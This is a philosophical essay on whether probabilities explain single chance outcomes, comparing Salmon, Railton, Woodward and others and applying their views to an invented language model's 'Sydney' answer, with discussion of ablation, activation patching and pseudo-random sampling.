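1. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, because the random draw comes only after the network has computed its logits.
2. Each activation therefore has the same value in every run in A.
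3. So for any property C of an activation, either every run in A has C or none does.
4. If every run has C, the runs with C are the whole class, so P(Sydney | A and C) = P(Sydney | A). If none does, there are no runs from which to get a probability given C.
5. In neither case does C meet the condition for statistical relevance.

Suppose the attention head from the ablation example has an activation of 3.1 on this prompt. If we run the prompt 10,000 times and group the runs by that activation, they all fall into one group, with about 1,170 "Sydney" answers. Grouping them by a neuron that has no effect on anything gives the same result. Greeno's measure is zero for both the head and the neuron, so the criterion cannot pick out any component as relevant to the answer.

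The first step is not always true in practice, because the batching that Hydari and Iqbal describe can make activations differ a little between runs. Those differences might then correlate with the output. But the correlation would be a poor guide to what each component contributes, because it would depend on which components the rounding errors happened to disturb, and by how much.

Longer outputs are another exception. If the model writes Sydney in one run and Canberra in another, its later input differs, and so do its later activations. Those differences can be statistically relevant to how the answer ends. The resampling experiment by Macar and colleagues relied on this variation. But if we hold fixed the prompt and everything the model has written before a given token, the activations behind that token's probabilities are also fixed, and the argument applies again.

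Adding other prompts to the class brings back the variation, but also the problem of the idle feature. It is better to add runs on the same prompt in which an experimenter has ablated the head. If the experimenter ablates it in a random half of the runs, the overall probability of Canberra is about 0.67. The probability is 0.867 with the head intact and 0.468 with it ablated, so the state of the head is now statistically relevant. Ablating the idle feature at random would make no such difference.

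This meets Salmon's condition, but only because the experimenter created the variation. Shalizi observes that Salmon's formulas don't distinguish P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y when we find that X has the value x, from P(Y | do(X = x)), its probability when we set X to x. Salmon understood the difference, as his theatre example shows, but had no notation for it. Shalizi suggests calling two values of X equivalent if setting X to either gives Y the same probability, and reports that Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt have worked out a theory along these lines. The argument about a single prompt doesn't affect this version, because we can ask what would happen if the head's activation were 0 even though it is 3.1 in every ordinary run.

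Salmon could also defend the original version by saying that it was never meant to describe a system's inner workings. Unless we count the draw, the runs on the bare prompt form a homogeneous class in which "Sydney" has a probability of 0.117. On his 1970 view, that completes the explanation of a single "Sydney" output. Why the probability is 0.117 is a separate question, and Salmon allowed that explanations drawn from scientific theories might have an entirely different structure from his model. The same two questions arise for uranium. An alpha particle has to escape through an energy barrier around the nucleus. The barrier is the same in every uranium-238 atom, so its height is not statistically relevant to which atoms decay, but physicists need that height to derive the half-life.

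## The view that an explanation describes the process that produces the probabilities

Railton's explanation of a uranium atom's decay starts with the energy barrier that Salmon's 1970 model leaves out. The idea behind his approach comes from Richard Jeffrey, who found it strained to speak of knowing why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, and preferred to speak of understanding the process. In a passage that Railton quotes, Jeffrey says that we state that the process is random and give the law it follows, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome".

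Jeffrey accepted an argument like Hempel's as an explanation only when the outcome was so probable that we could treat it as certain in any practical decision. Railton objected that if understanding the process is what matters, the size of the probability can't matter. Ignoring tiny chances makes sense when we are deciding what to do, but not when we are explaining something that has already happened.

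### Railton's four steps

Railton calls his model deductive-nomological-probabilistic ("nomological" means "based on laws"). Suppose that a uranium-238 nucleus emits an alpha particle during a particular minute. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability of this was about 3 in 10¹⁶. The explanation goes as follows:

1. **Derive a probabilistic law from theory.** The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 MeV (million electronvolts), and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 MeV high. In classical physics the particle could never get out, but quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of being outside. Solving the theory's basic equation for this barrier, with some simplifying assumptions about the inside of the nucleus, yields a decay constant, λ. The law is that every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle in any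 interval of length t, unless outside radiation disturbs it.
2. **State the facts of the case.** This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation disturbed it.
3. **Deduce the probability.** This nucleus had a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying in that minute.
4. **Add in parentheses what happened.** (And it did decay.)

The deduction works only if the law gives a probability to each nucleus. If we knew only that half the atoms in a large sample decay within 4.5 billion years, we could deduce nothing about any one of them. Railton therefore treats the probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of the single nucleus, and admits that the model fails if nobody can make sense of propensities. He also requires the process to be truly random.

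The parenthesis doesn't follow from the other steps, and Salmon points out that using it as a premise would make the explanation circular. Railton keeps it because without it we would have explained only the decay's probability, not the decay itself. It also lets us connect one explanation to the next. To explain a mark that the particle left on a photographic plate, we need the premise that the decay took place, not just that it had a probability of 3 in 10¹⁶.

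Railton says that this account explains "why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did". It doesn't explain why the decay had to happen or why anyone should have expected it, since it didn't have to happen and nobody should have expected it. Railton could add other facts, such as the temperature of the laboratory and what the experimenters believed, but he leaves them out because they had no effect on the chance of decay. A factor belongs in the explanation if it helps to determine that chance, even if it never varies from one atom to another, so the barrier belongs there.

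### Truth instead of maximal specificity

Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity made explanations depend on what we happen to know. Railton requires only that the premises be true.

Railton tests this on a complication in uranium-238, which emits about 23 per cent of its alpha particles with an energy of 4.13 MeV and the rest with 4.18 MeV. Suppose a physicist explains a decay by the general law and then measures the particle's energy as 4.18 MeV. Railton argues that the physicist need not replace the explanation with a more specific one. According to nuclear theory, all the nuclei are in the same state before they decay. Each has one probability of decaying at 4.13 MeV and another of decaying at 4.18 MeV, and the general law gives the sum of the two. That law still explains why the nucleus decayed. Why it decayed at 4.18 MeV is a different question, and using the general law to answer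 it would be a logical mistake, because nothing about energies follows from that law.

Railton then imagines two kinds of uranium-238 nucleus, each able to emit particles of only one energy. In that case no nucleus would have the probability that the general law gives to all of them. The law would be false, even if it correctly predicted how fast large samples decay. The explanation would have been wrong even before anyone discovered the two kinds.

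The invented language model illustrates both situations. On the bare prompt about Australia, it names a wrong city with a probability of 0.133, the sum of 0.117 for Sydney and 0.016 for Melbourne. All three figures are true of every run, and the right one depends on whether the question is why the model got the capital wrong or why it wrote Sydney. The Opera House example is like the two kinds of nucleus, because the overall rate of 0.165 for Sydney is not the probability on any single request. An engineer who cites that rate to explain one answer is relying on a false law, whether or not the engineer has seen the log.

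Railton still requires some specificity. His laws are true only if no further factor divides the cases into groups with different probabilities, and Salmon notes that this closely matches his own demand for homogeneous classes. But whether an explanation is good no longer depends on what anyone knows. When Jones's doctors read that he once had mononucleosis without swollen glands, they discover that they never had a good explanation of the swelling.

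The drawback is that we may be unable to tell whether an explanation is true. Railton accepts that it may be impossible to directly test a single nucleus's probability of decaying. Access to a language model's logits removes most of this difficulty.

### Does the chance itself explain anything?

In *How chance explains*, Hicks and Wilson (2021) hold that the setup explains the outcome. The chance explains why the setup explains the outcome, but is not part of that explanation. Suppose a physicist isolates an atom of bohrium, a very unstable element, and it decays 30 seconds later. On their view, the atom decayed because the physicist had isolated an unstable atom. The high chance of decay explains why isolating such an atom explains its decay.

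People who leave the chance out of an explanation give two arguments. The first is that only events can be causes. Isolating an atom is an event that happens at a certain time and place, but the atom's being likely to decay is not a further event, so it can't cause anything. The second is that including the chance leads to double counting. The setup causes the outcome and also fixes the chance, so if the chance helped to explain the outcome too, the setup would be explaining it by two separate routes.

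Both arguments are about causal explanation, but Railton (1981) doubts that every explanation of a chance event is causal. His example, in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, is a milkweed plant that survives a dose of herbicide. A healthy plant has a 0.9999 probability of surviving the next 24 hours, and a sprayed plant has a 0.05 probability. The spraying belongs in the explanation of the plant's survival because it is part of why the probability was 0.05, but it would be odd to call it a cause of the survival. By the same reasoning, an attention head that raises the probability of "Canberra" belongs in the explanation of the output "Sydney", although it makes that output less likely.

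For most purposes the two views call for the same information. Hicks and Wilson agree that to understand an outcome we need to know both the setup and how it leads to the outcome. But on their view, the answer to "why did the model write 'Sydney'?" is just that somebody ran this model on this prompt at temperature 1. Everything that interpretability research could add would answer a further question, which is how that setup could lead to "Sydney".

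They also consider such an explanation only partial, because a full one would guarantee the outcome. They concede that this is partly a choice of words. One could equally call the explanation full, because no further fact could be added to the setup.

### The same steps for a language model

Railton counts a statement as a law only if it follows from theory without appeal to particular facts. A statement about one company's model would fail this test, as would the statement that all Neanderthals lived in the late Pleistocene. The model's weights therefore have to go in with the facts of the case, along with the prompt. The explanation of "Sydney" then looks like this:

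1. Any network with this architecture and these weights, running on this prompt at temperature 1, has a probability of 0.117 of writing "Sydney", provided that nothing interferes with the computation. (A derivation of this law comes first.)
2. This model had those weights, a user ran it on that prompt at temperature 1, and nothing interfered.
3. So this run had a probability of 0.117 of producing "Sydney".
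4. (And it did.)

The proviso corresponds to Railton's clause about outside radiation and excludes, for example, the small shifts that batching can cause. The facts in the second step make up the setup, in Hicks and Wilson's sense.

### Why running the network is not enough

The easiest way to derive the figure of 0.117 is to run the network. This calculation, called a forward pass, uses ordinary arithmetic to turn the text into logits, which determine the probabilities exactly. If Railton's derivation only had to be valid, anyone who could run a model could fully explain its outputs, and interpretability research would have nothing to add.

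But Railton asks for more than validity. Suppose someone explains a storm by citing a fall in air pressure and a law that such falls bring bad weather. This identifies the cause, and anyone who could control the pressure could use the law to control the weather. Railton still thinks this is a poor explanation until we know the mechanism by which falling pressure changes the weather. Hempel would have treated describing that mechanism as a separate explanation of the law, but Railton and Salmon both consider it an essential part of explaining the storm.

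In his 1981 paper, Railton observes that a physics textbook solves the equation for alpha decay, but also describes the nucleus as a well that holds the particle in and shows that the particle escapes by tunnelling, which happens at other barriers too. He admits that he has nothing very definite to say about what counts as describing a mechanism.

A forward pass computes the probabilities without explaining them. Millière and Buckner write that one could in principle describe a language model completely as one giant mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. For example, a forward pass on a prompt asking for Australia's capital shows that Canberra's logit is 2 higher than Sydney's. It doesn't show which of the network's multiplications are responsible for that gap, or whether the same ones help the model name Canada's capital.

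The same numbers in the invented example could have a more illuminating derivation. Training texts about Australia often mention both cities, and most of the network's components together give each city a logit of 2. One attention head carries the information that the prompt asks for a capital, which adds 2 to Canberra's logit and accounts for the whole gap between the two cities. If this account is right, the two cities should be about equally probable on a prompt that mentions Australia without asking for its capital, which a researcher could check.

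Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can find accounts of this kind for real networks. They propose studying a complex network as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into simpler functions and finding the parts that perform them. Their main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons in its early layers that detects curves. To rule out that these neurons were recognising particular curved objects, the researchers tested them with artificial images, and the neurons responded to a curve whatever its colour or fill. One of the researchers then used the group's account of how the neurons work together to set the weights of another network by hand, and its curve detectors responded much as the originals did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but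 the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences. Neurons that respond to simple edges feed into others that respond to lines and slight curves, and these feed into the curve detectors.

The hand-built version is good evidence that the description captured how the circuit works, because someone used the description to reproduce the behaviour. But it covers only one function in the early layers, and deriving the figure of 0.117 would require an account that extends to the logits.

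Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adds the example of a small language model in which researchers at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for legal language and one for DNA sequences. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, and activating particular features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

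Rabiza also considers whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation has to specify every part that makes a causal difference, including the physical parts, but a network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza answers that a mechanistic explanation of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some structure. A sketch is enough for Railton's first step, because the choice of chip hardly affects the probabilities.

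Nobody can yet give a complete account of this kind for a large model, but Railton doesn't require one. His 1981 paper treats the full set of steps as an ideal, and any true statement that reduces our uncertainty about the ideal explanation is explanatory to some degree. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" explains a little, and a textbook chapter explains much more. Finding the attention head would therefore explain something, even if we still didn't understand the rest of the network. A forward pass would too, because it gives the correct probability, which is part of the ideal explanation. This standard is very permissive, and Railton admits that even being told the ideal explanation is more than a hundred words long would be explanatory, if only barely.

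### One explanation for two answers

If the model had written "Canberra", the weights, the prompt and the mechanism would have been the same, and only the probability and the parenthesis in the explanation would differ. Any explanation like this fails Mellor's test, and a user who asks why the model wrote "Sydney" might reasonably object to it too.

Railton replies that an explanation of a chance outcome doesn't show why it occurred rather than its opposite, and "should not try". If there were a reason why "Sydney" came up instead of "Canberra", the process would not have been chance, so a user who asks for that reason is asking for information that doesn't exist. Railton compares the request to asking why there is negative charge but no negative gravity, which current physics doesn't explain.

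Hicks and Wilson reply that the setup explains why an outcome occurred rather than not occurring, but that often nothing explains why it occurred rather than some other possible outcome. These two questions are hard to separate for a language model. If the invented model hadn't written "Sydney", it would have written "Canberra" or "Melbourne", so asking why it wrote "Sydney" rather than not writing it amounts to asking why it didn't write one of the others instead.

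They also mention a weaker contrast, between the outcome and no outcome at all. The reply succeeds for this contrast, because the weights and the prompt explain why the model named a city and why "Sydney" was one of the cities it could have named.

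## The view that probabilities can be explained but single outcomes cannot

Railton accepts that nothing explains why the model wrote "Sydney" rather than "Canberra", but he holds that the process explains why it wrote "Sydney". James Woodward denies that the process explains this. On his view, we can explain why the model had a probability of 0.117 of writing "Sydney", but citing that probability does not explain why the model wrote it.

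Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* (1989), a discussion of Salmon's later work, sets out this view briefly, and his *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* defends it at length. Woodward uses "statistical explanation" to mean one that explains a single outcome, or a fact about a group of outcomes, by giving it a probability that may be less than 1. He says that nearly everyone who has written on the subject believes in such explanations and disagrees only about what a good one requires.

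### Explanation as dependence

For Woodward, an explanation shows what the explanandum depends on. He tests for this with the what-if-things-had-been-different condition. If X is what somebody cites and Y is the explanandum, then at least one statement of this form must be true:

If X had been different in such and such a way, Y would have been different.

When the condition holds, X is a difference-maker for Y. This is about what would happen if somebody intervened on X, so it doesn't allow reasoning backwards from effects to causes. For example, pushing a barometer's needle up wouldn't change the air pressure, so the reading doesn't explain the pressure.

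Woodward's main example is a particle that meets an energy barrier, as in Railton's account of alpha decay. If the particle has less energy than the height of the barrier, its probability of getting through is approximately

P = exp(−(2/ħ) ∫ √(2m(V(x) − E)) dx)

Here m is the particle's mass, E is its energy, V(x) is the height of the barrier at point x, and ħ is a constant of nature. The integral runs across the width of the barrier. For an electron whose energy is 1 electronvolt below the top of a flat barrier half a nanometre wide, the formula gives a probability of about 0.006. Doubling the barrier's width would lower the probability to about 0.00004, and raising the original barrier by 1 electronvolt would lower it to about 0.0007.

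The derivation explains the probability by showing how it would change with the barrier and the particle's energy. Physicists can use the underlying Schrödinger equation to answer similar questions about many other systems. Woodward thought in 1989 that this breadth was essential. In his view, a theory that merely listed the half-lives of various atoms would explain nothing, because those half-lives are among the things physicists want to explain.

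### Why a probability makes no difference to one decay

Suppose a radium atom had a probability p of decaying within a certain interval, and it did decay. If p explained the decay, there would have to be some other value of p at which the atom would not have decayed. But the atom might still have decayed if p had been much lower, and might not have decayed if p had been much higher. Woodward adds that even a probability of zero doesn't rule an event out. In standard probability theory, a continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any given exact value, yet it always takes one.

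He also suggests, more tentatively, that nobody can intervene on a probability by itself. We can change a coin's probability of landing heads by shifting the weight inside it, but we can't change that probability without changing something it depends on.

One reply is to relax the condition and require only that the atom *might* not have decayed if its probability of decaying had been different. Woodward answers that almost anything would then count as an explanation. Suppose the atom is in Los Angeles and the sun is shining in Shanghai. If it had been raining in Shanghai, the atom might not have decayed, since it might not have decayed in any case. The weather in Shanghai therefore meets the relaxed condition, though it obviously doesn't explain the decay.

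Another proposal is that X explains an outcome if changing X would have changed the outcome's chance. This excludes the weather, but Woodward replies that it describes what the chance depends on rather than what the outcome depends on. He imagines a fair coin lying heads up on a table that nobody has tossed. If somebody had tossed the coin, its chance of being heads up would have been different, but the fact that nobody did doesn't explain why it is heads up.

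These arguments succeed against anyone who treats the probability as a further cause of the outcome, but they are less effective against Railton. Woodward says that theories of explanation that don't require dependence face many counterexamples, such as the man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. But Railton includes only facts that the chance depends on, so he leaves the pills out too, because they have no effect on the man's chance of pregnancy. He and Woodward therefore agree about which facts are worth finding but disagree about whether those facts explain the outcome or only its chance.

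### Syphilis and paresis

Woodward's position still allows some chance events to be explained. Salmon used paresis to argue that an improbable outcome can be explained, since only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis develop it. Woodward agrees that a patient's syphilis explains their paresis, but he thinks so because only untreated syphilis causes paresis, so the patient would not have developed it without syphilis.

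This explanation doesn't use the figure of one quarter, so a doctor who didn't know the figure could give it just as well. Woodward supports the point by comparing Jones with Smith, who also has untreated syphilis but never develops paresis, an outcome with a probability of 0.75. An elitist has to say that the syphilis explains why Smith avoided paresis better than it explains why Jones developed it, while an egalitarian has to say that it explains both equally well. Most of us would say that it explains why Jones developed paresis but not why Smith avoided it, and Woodward's condition gives the same answer.

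The condition also supports the principle that the same circumstances can't explain an outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another. Salmon found this principle intuitive but had to reject it, and it is close to Mellor's test. Mellor concluded that only probable outcomes have explanations, whereas Woodward thinks an improbable outcome can have one if something made the difference to it.

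The same reasoning applies to the blue-eyed child in Clatterbuck's example from genetics. The child inherited the blue-eye version of the gene from both parents, and would have had brown eyes if either parent had passed on the brown-eye version. These facts explain the child's eye colour without using the probability of 0.25.

Now suppose that Jones has both syphilis and a second condition that can cause paresis with a probability of 0.1, and that together they give him a 0.35 probability of developing it. Woodward concludes that we can no longer say the syphilis explains Jones's paresis, because the other condition might have caused it alone.

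Woodward says that the statement "without syphilis, Jones would not have developed paresis" is false in this case because we can't rule out paresis without syphilis. But that shows only that we don't know whether the statement is true. A pathologist might be able to find out which condition damaged Jones's brain. If there is no fact about which condition did, however, Woodward's conclusion holds.

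Hicks and Wilson suspect that people deny that chance events have explanations mainly because they expect a full explanation to guarantee its outcome. That reason doesn't fit Woodward, who accepts syphilis as an explanation of paresis even if nothing determines which syphilis patients develop it. He requires that the outcome would not have happened without the cause.

### Frequencies as evidence

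Woodward also denies that probabilities explain frequencies, such as the fact that about a tenth of the atoms in a large sample decayed within an hour. A probability does not entail any particular frequency in a finite sample. The laws of large numbers make it only probable that the frequency is close to the probability, so explaining the frequency this way again means explaining an outcome by giving it a probability below 1. If a 0.97 probability of writing "Sydney" between 1,100 and 1,240 times in 10,000 runs can explain why a model did so, it is hard to see why a 0.97 probability of giving a particular answer couldn't also explain that single answer.

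Woodward treats frequencies as evidence for probabilities, which raises the question of how an outcome can support a theory that doesn't explain it. Strevens and Clatterbuck both link support to explanation, and each uses the link to defend a view about which outcomes have explanations. Woodward replies that ordinary statistical tests don't involve explanation. A statistician rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair because the test would rarely reject that hypothesis if it were true. Textbooks on hypothesis testing don't discuss what makes a good explanation.

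Choosing the theory that makes each outcome most probable can also mislead, as it would have with Mendel's genetics. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. Each of those six heads would be more probable if the coin's chance of heads were 0.9 than if it were 0.5. But the probability of getting exactly six heads in ten tosses is 0.205 with a fair coin and only 0.011 with a coin that has a 0.9 chance of heads.

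Elsewhere in science, too, evidence for a fact may not explain it. Physicists can calculate the gravitational constant by measuring two masses, the distance between them and the force they exert on each other. These measurements are good evidence of the constant's value, but they don't explain why it has that value.

Woodward then asks what we would lose by giving up statistical explanations. Two physicists could agree on every probability that quantum mechanics implies and on what each probability depends on, while only one of them claims that the theory also explains each single decay, however improbable. This extra claim never changes the physicist's opinion of a theory, so Woodward calls it an idle wheel. In 1989 he illustrated the point with Niels Bohr's 1913 quantum theory, which correctly predicted the light that hydrogen emits but assumed that electrons could have only certain energies.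 Modern quantum mechanics derives those energies, and it also predicts that particles can cross barriers, which Bohr's theory didn't. We can see that the modern theory explains more without asking whether either theory explains what a particular electron did.

This is a good argument about how scientists choose between theories. But people also ask about single events when they aren't choosing between theories, as the user who got "Sydney" does. Such questions may have answers even though physicists can do without them. Woodward's case about single outcomes therefore depends on his account of explanation as dependence.

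### The case for chances that explain frequencies

In *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, the philosopher Nina Emery (2012) argues that chances are the probabilities that explain the frequencies associated with them. In one of Emery's examples, a physicist sends a stream of silver atoms through a set of magnets. Each atom swerves either up or down, and most go up. Emery assumes that the laws are not deterministic, so no feature of the atoms distinguishes those that go up from those that go down.

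If the high chance of going up doesn't explain why most of the atoms went up, it is hard to think what would, and a pattern that holds in repeated experiments starts to look like a coincidence. Many philosophers share this motivation. Hicks and Wilson quote Alan Hájek's remark that "we posit chances in order to explain the stability of these relative frequencies".

Woodward objects that a definition like Emery's begs the question by assuming that probabilities explain outcomes. He prefers the mathematical notion of probability, which has no built-in connection with explanation. *A Reply to Nina Emery* (2022) raises a different doubt. If the only evidence for the thing that supposedly explains a pattern is the pattern itself, we may reasonably suspect that the explanation is wrong and that perhaps the pattern has none. This doubt has some force for silver atoms but none for a language model,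 because a researcher can compute the probability of "Sydney" from the logits before sampling an answer.

According to Hicks and Wilson, Emery has also argued that events depend on laws in a way that is neither causal nor like how a whole depends on its parts. If so, a frequency could depend on a chance even though the chance doesn't cause it. Woodward thinks introducing a new kind of explanation to save these cases is ad hoc. If philosophers could add a new kind whenever an example seemed to need one, they would have no principled way to settle whether something is an explanation.

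For large numbers of outcomes, though, Woodward's own condition seems to support his opponents' view. Suppose that one component of the invented model adds 2 to Sydney's logit on the bare prompt and has no other effect. With the component, 10,000 runs give about 1,170 "Sydney" answers. Ablating it lowers Sydney's logit from 2 to 0 and its probability from 0.117 to 0.018, so 10,000 runs give about 177. The probability of getting 1,100 or more without the component is below 1 in 10⁴⁹⁰. It is therefore natural to say that the model would not have written "Sydney" 1,100 times if the researcher had ablated the component.

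If Woodward insisted that even this tiny probability makes the statement false, his standard would also threaten the statements he relies on. Emery's thesis discusses arguments that current physics makes most ordinary statements of this kind untrue, presumably including statements about what would have happened if somebody had not dropped a plate or caught a disease. Anyone who wants to keep those statements has to allow that a tiny chance of an exception doesn't matter. With that allowance, the component meets Woodward's condition for the total of about 1,170.

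This only partly supports Emery, because the difference-maker here is the component, not the chance. It fits better with the view of Hicks and Wilson, who say that about half of a sample of carbon-11 atoms decayed in 20 minutes because they were all carbon-11 atoms, and that the chance explains why this is an explanation. The argument also doesn't extend to small numbers of runs. The probability that the model writes "Sydney" at least once in ten runs is 0.71 with the component and 0.16 without it, so at least one "Sydney" could easily have turned up either way. There is no sharp line between ten runs and 10,000. Woodward is therefore right about single outcomes and small samples, but too strict about very large ones.

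### What the component explains

The drop from 0.117 to 0.018 shows that the probability of "Sydney" depends on the component, just as the electron's probability of crossing depends on the width of the barrier. A researcher can also weaken or strengthen the component instead of removing it, which answers more what-if questions:

| Component's contribution | Sydney's logit | Probability of "Sydney" |
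|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 0.018 |
| Halved | 1 | 0.047 |
| Normal | 2 | 0.117 |
| Doubled | 4 | 0.495 |

For the user who got "Sydney", the relevant statement is "without this component, the model would not have written 'Sydney'". The model might have written it anyway, since it would still have had a probability of 0.018 of doing so. The component is therefore like Jones's syphilis when he also has the second condition. The case for Woodward's conclusion is stronger here, because there is no equivalent of the pathologist's evidence. The softmax combines all the logits into one set of probabilities before the sampler makes its draw, so nothing in the network could show whether this "Sydney" came from the component's share of the probability or from the rest. (The draw itself might settle whether the answer would have changed, and *Heads or Tails* (2025) includes the random number as a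 variable in its causal model of text generation.)

While every token has some probability, no component can be the only possible cause of an answer, as syphilis is of paresis. A cut-off changes this. Suppose an application discards every token with a probability below 0.05 and rescales the others. With the component, "Sydney" survives the cut-off and has a probability of 0.119. Without it, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.018 and is discarded, so the model can only write "Canberra". The model would therefore not have written "Sydney" without the component, so on Woodward's account the component explains that single answer, even though the answer was improbable and the cut-off did not change the network.

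Without a cut-off, Woodward's view gives the user very little. An engineer can explain what the figure of 0.117 depends on, but citing that figure as the reason for the answer would not help the user. Woodward illustrates this with an ice cube in warm water. Someone puzzled that the ice is melting learns little from hearing that ice in warm water nearly always melts, because that only makes the puzzle more general.

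The view does help users avoid a common mistake. Two people who send the same prompt and get different cities may look for a difference in how the model arrived at each answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* attributes the different answers to two independent random draws and denies that the model "reasons differently" in the two cases.

### Logits and probabilities as explananda

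Much of interpretability already works as Woodward recommends. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher patches a prompt about the Colosseum and observes how the logits for Rome and Paris change, without sampling an answer.

Circuit tracing, which maps how signals pass through a network on one prompt, also stops before a token is sampled. It produces an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the output logits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this graph as splitting up the features' contributions to the logits on a fixed prompt.

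Explaining a logit is different from explaining a probability, however, and the choice between them can change which parts of a network look important. In the invented model, lowering Canberra's logit by 2 reduces its probability by 40 percentage points, while the same change reduces Sydney's by 10 points and Melbourne's by only 1.4. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The researchers patched parts of the network at each token of prompts that ask for a fact. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more when they measured probability than when they measured the difference between two logits. In one version of the experiment, the ratio they used to compare that token's effect was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

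*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives two reasons for using logits. Each component adds directly to the logits, if we ignore a rescaling step near the end of the network, so its contribution has a loosely causal meaning. Logits also reveal components that lower an answer's score, whereas the probability of an unlikely answer is close to zero with or without those components. The paper reports both logits and probabilities because they provide complementary information.

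Woodward's condition allows an explanation of either the logit or the probability, since both depend on the network in ways a researcher can test. But explaining Sydney's logit isn't enough to explain why its probability is 0.117, because the probability also depends on the temperature and the other two logits. A developer who wants to know why the model so often gives the wrong capital needs an explanation of the probability.

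Some experiments count changed predictions instead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) tested patches meant to make a model complete a sentence with the wrong one of two names. Before patching, the right name's logit was higher by about 3.5 on average, which makes it about 33 times as probable. A patch that cut this gap to 0.5 would reduce the ratio to 1.6 without changing which name is more probable, so a count of changed predictions would miss it. The paper treats the logit difference as the better measure of a patch's success. Under greedy decoding, though, changing the prediction changes the output, so a patch that does this meets Woodward's condition for a single answer.

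The choice of which logits to trace also matters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces the most probable tokens, up to five, until they cover at least 80 per cent of the probability, and scores its ablations by how they change the probability of the top token. In the invented model, Canberra's probability of 0.867 would meet that target alone, so the graph would leave Sydney out. To explain even Sydney's probability of 0.117, a researcher would have to add its logit by hand.

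## Whether the random seed explains a single response

Railton and Woodward agree that nothing explains why a truly random process had one outcome instead of another. But the draws used to sample a language model's output are usually pseudo-random, and the seed fixes them. If the seed produces a draw of 0.90 on the bare prompt about Australia, the invented model must write "Sydney". The single answer may therefore have an explanation, although that explanation would leave out how the network works.

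### Railton's objection to pseudo-random chance

Railton's model covers only processes that are truly random. He contrasts these with "pseudo-random" processes, which look random only because nobody knows or controls their starting conditions. He holds that such a process cannot be explained statistically, because no probabilistic law governs it, and writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". Suppose that every patient with mononucleosis starts out either in a condition that always leads to swollen glands or in one that never does. The 99 per cent rate of swelling would then only show how common the first condition is, and would not explain any patient's swelling.

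Runs of the invented model divide in the same way. The sampler looks up its draw on a line from 0 to 1, and "Sydney" is certain if the draw falls between 0.867 and 0.984 and impossible otherwise. No run has a probability of 0.117 of producing "Sydney", so the law in the first step of Railton's explanation is false. The draws look random, but that doesn't make the law true, because Railton cares about how a sequence came about, whatever its pattern. He points out that a truly random coin could, by luck, land heads on exactly the even-numbered tosses.

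He accepts that this also rules out explaining roulette results or the weather by probabilities, if those processes are deterministic. He would keep the probabilities because they are useful, but only as descriptions.

The objection oddly implies that if a provider replaced its random number generator with a device that measures radioactive decay, the figure of 0.117 would begin to explain the model's answers, even though the network stayed the same and users noticed no difference. Railton could reply that an explanation depends on how an outcome came about, whether or not anyone can tell. Either way, a developer who asks why the figure is 0.117 gets the same answer, because the softmax computes the figure from the logits before the sampler uses a random number.

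### Chance in a deterministic process

Other philosophers deny that chance requires random laws. Emery sets out the view they oppose, which David Lewis made influential. On this view, only something that is still open can have a chance between 0 and 1, and nothing is open in a deterministic world, because the present state and the laws already fix the whole future. Emery imagines a second world in which a hidden feature determines which way each silver atom swerves, but physicists can't find out which atoms have it. These physicists would adopt the same theory as those in the original world, on which the next atom is very likely to go up.

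Emery argues that if we count only the original world's probabilities as chances, the distinction between chances and other probabilities has no use in science. Emery takes chances in a deterministic world to be objective measures over a class of alternative possibilities. For the invented model, the alternatives would be the draws the generator could have produced, and the measure would be length along the line. The figure of 0.117 then meets Emery's definition of a chance, because it explains why about 1,170 runs in 10,000 give "Sydney".

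This explanation also depends on the generator spreading its draws evenly. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) sets out Strevens's analysis of why a deterministic device can do this, which uses a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sections of equal width. The speed of a spin determines where the wheel stops, but a slightly faster spin changes red to black, and a slightly faster one again changes it back to red. Any small range of speeds therefore contains about as many that give red as give black, so about half of anyone's spins will give red unless they can control the speed very precisely. A well-designed generator has a similar property, because it turns neighbouring seeds into widely scattered draws. About 11.7 per cent of the seeds in any long run of numbers will give "Sydney", so it makes little difference whether an application counts its seeds up from 1 or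 takes them from a clock.

In *Depth* (2008), Strevens claims that a probabilistic explanation of this kind can be better than a deterministic one, even for someone who has both. Suppose that 500 spins give between 200 and 300 reds. A list of the speed of every spin would entail this result, but Strevens thinks it is a much worse explanation because it is full of details that made no difference.

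Gijsbers disagrees, using another of Strevens's examples. After a drought on one of the Galápagos islands in 1976, the average beak size of the finches increased, because the only food left was large, tough nuts that big-beaked birds could crack more easily. Strevens says that any further detail would make this explanation worse. Gijsbers imagines that the average would have fallen if four particular big-beaked finches had not escaped from predators. In that case their escapes made a difference, so including them improves an explanation of what happened that year. Biologists leave them out because they want an account that also applies to other droughts.

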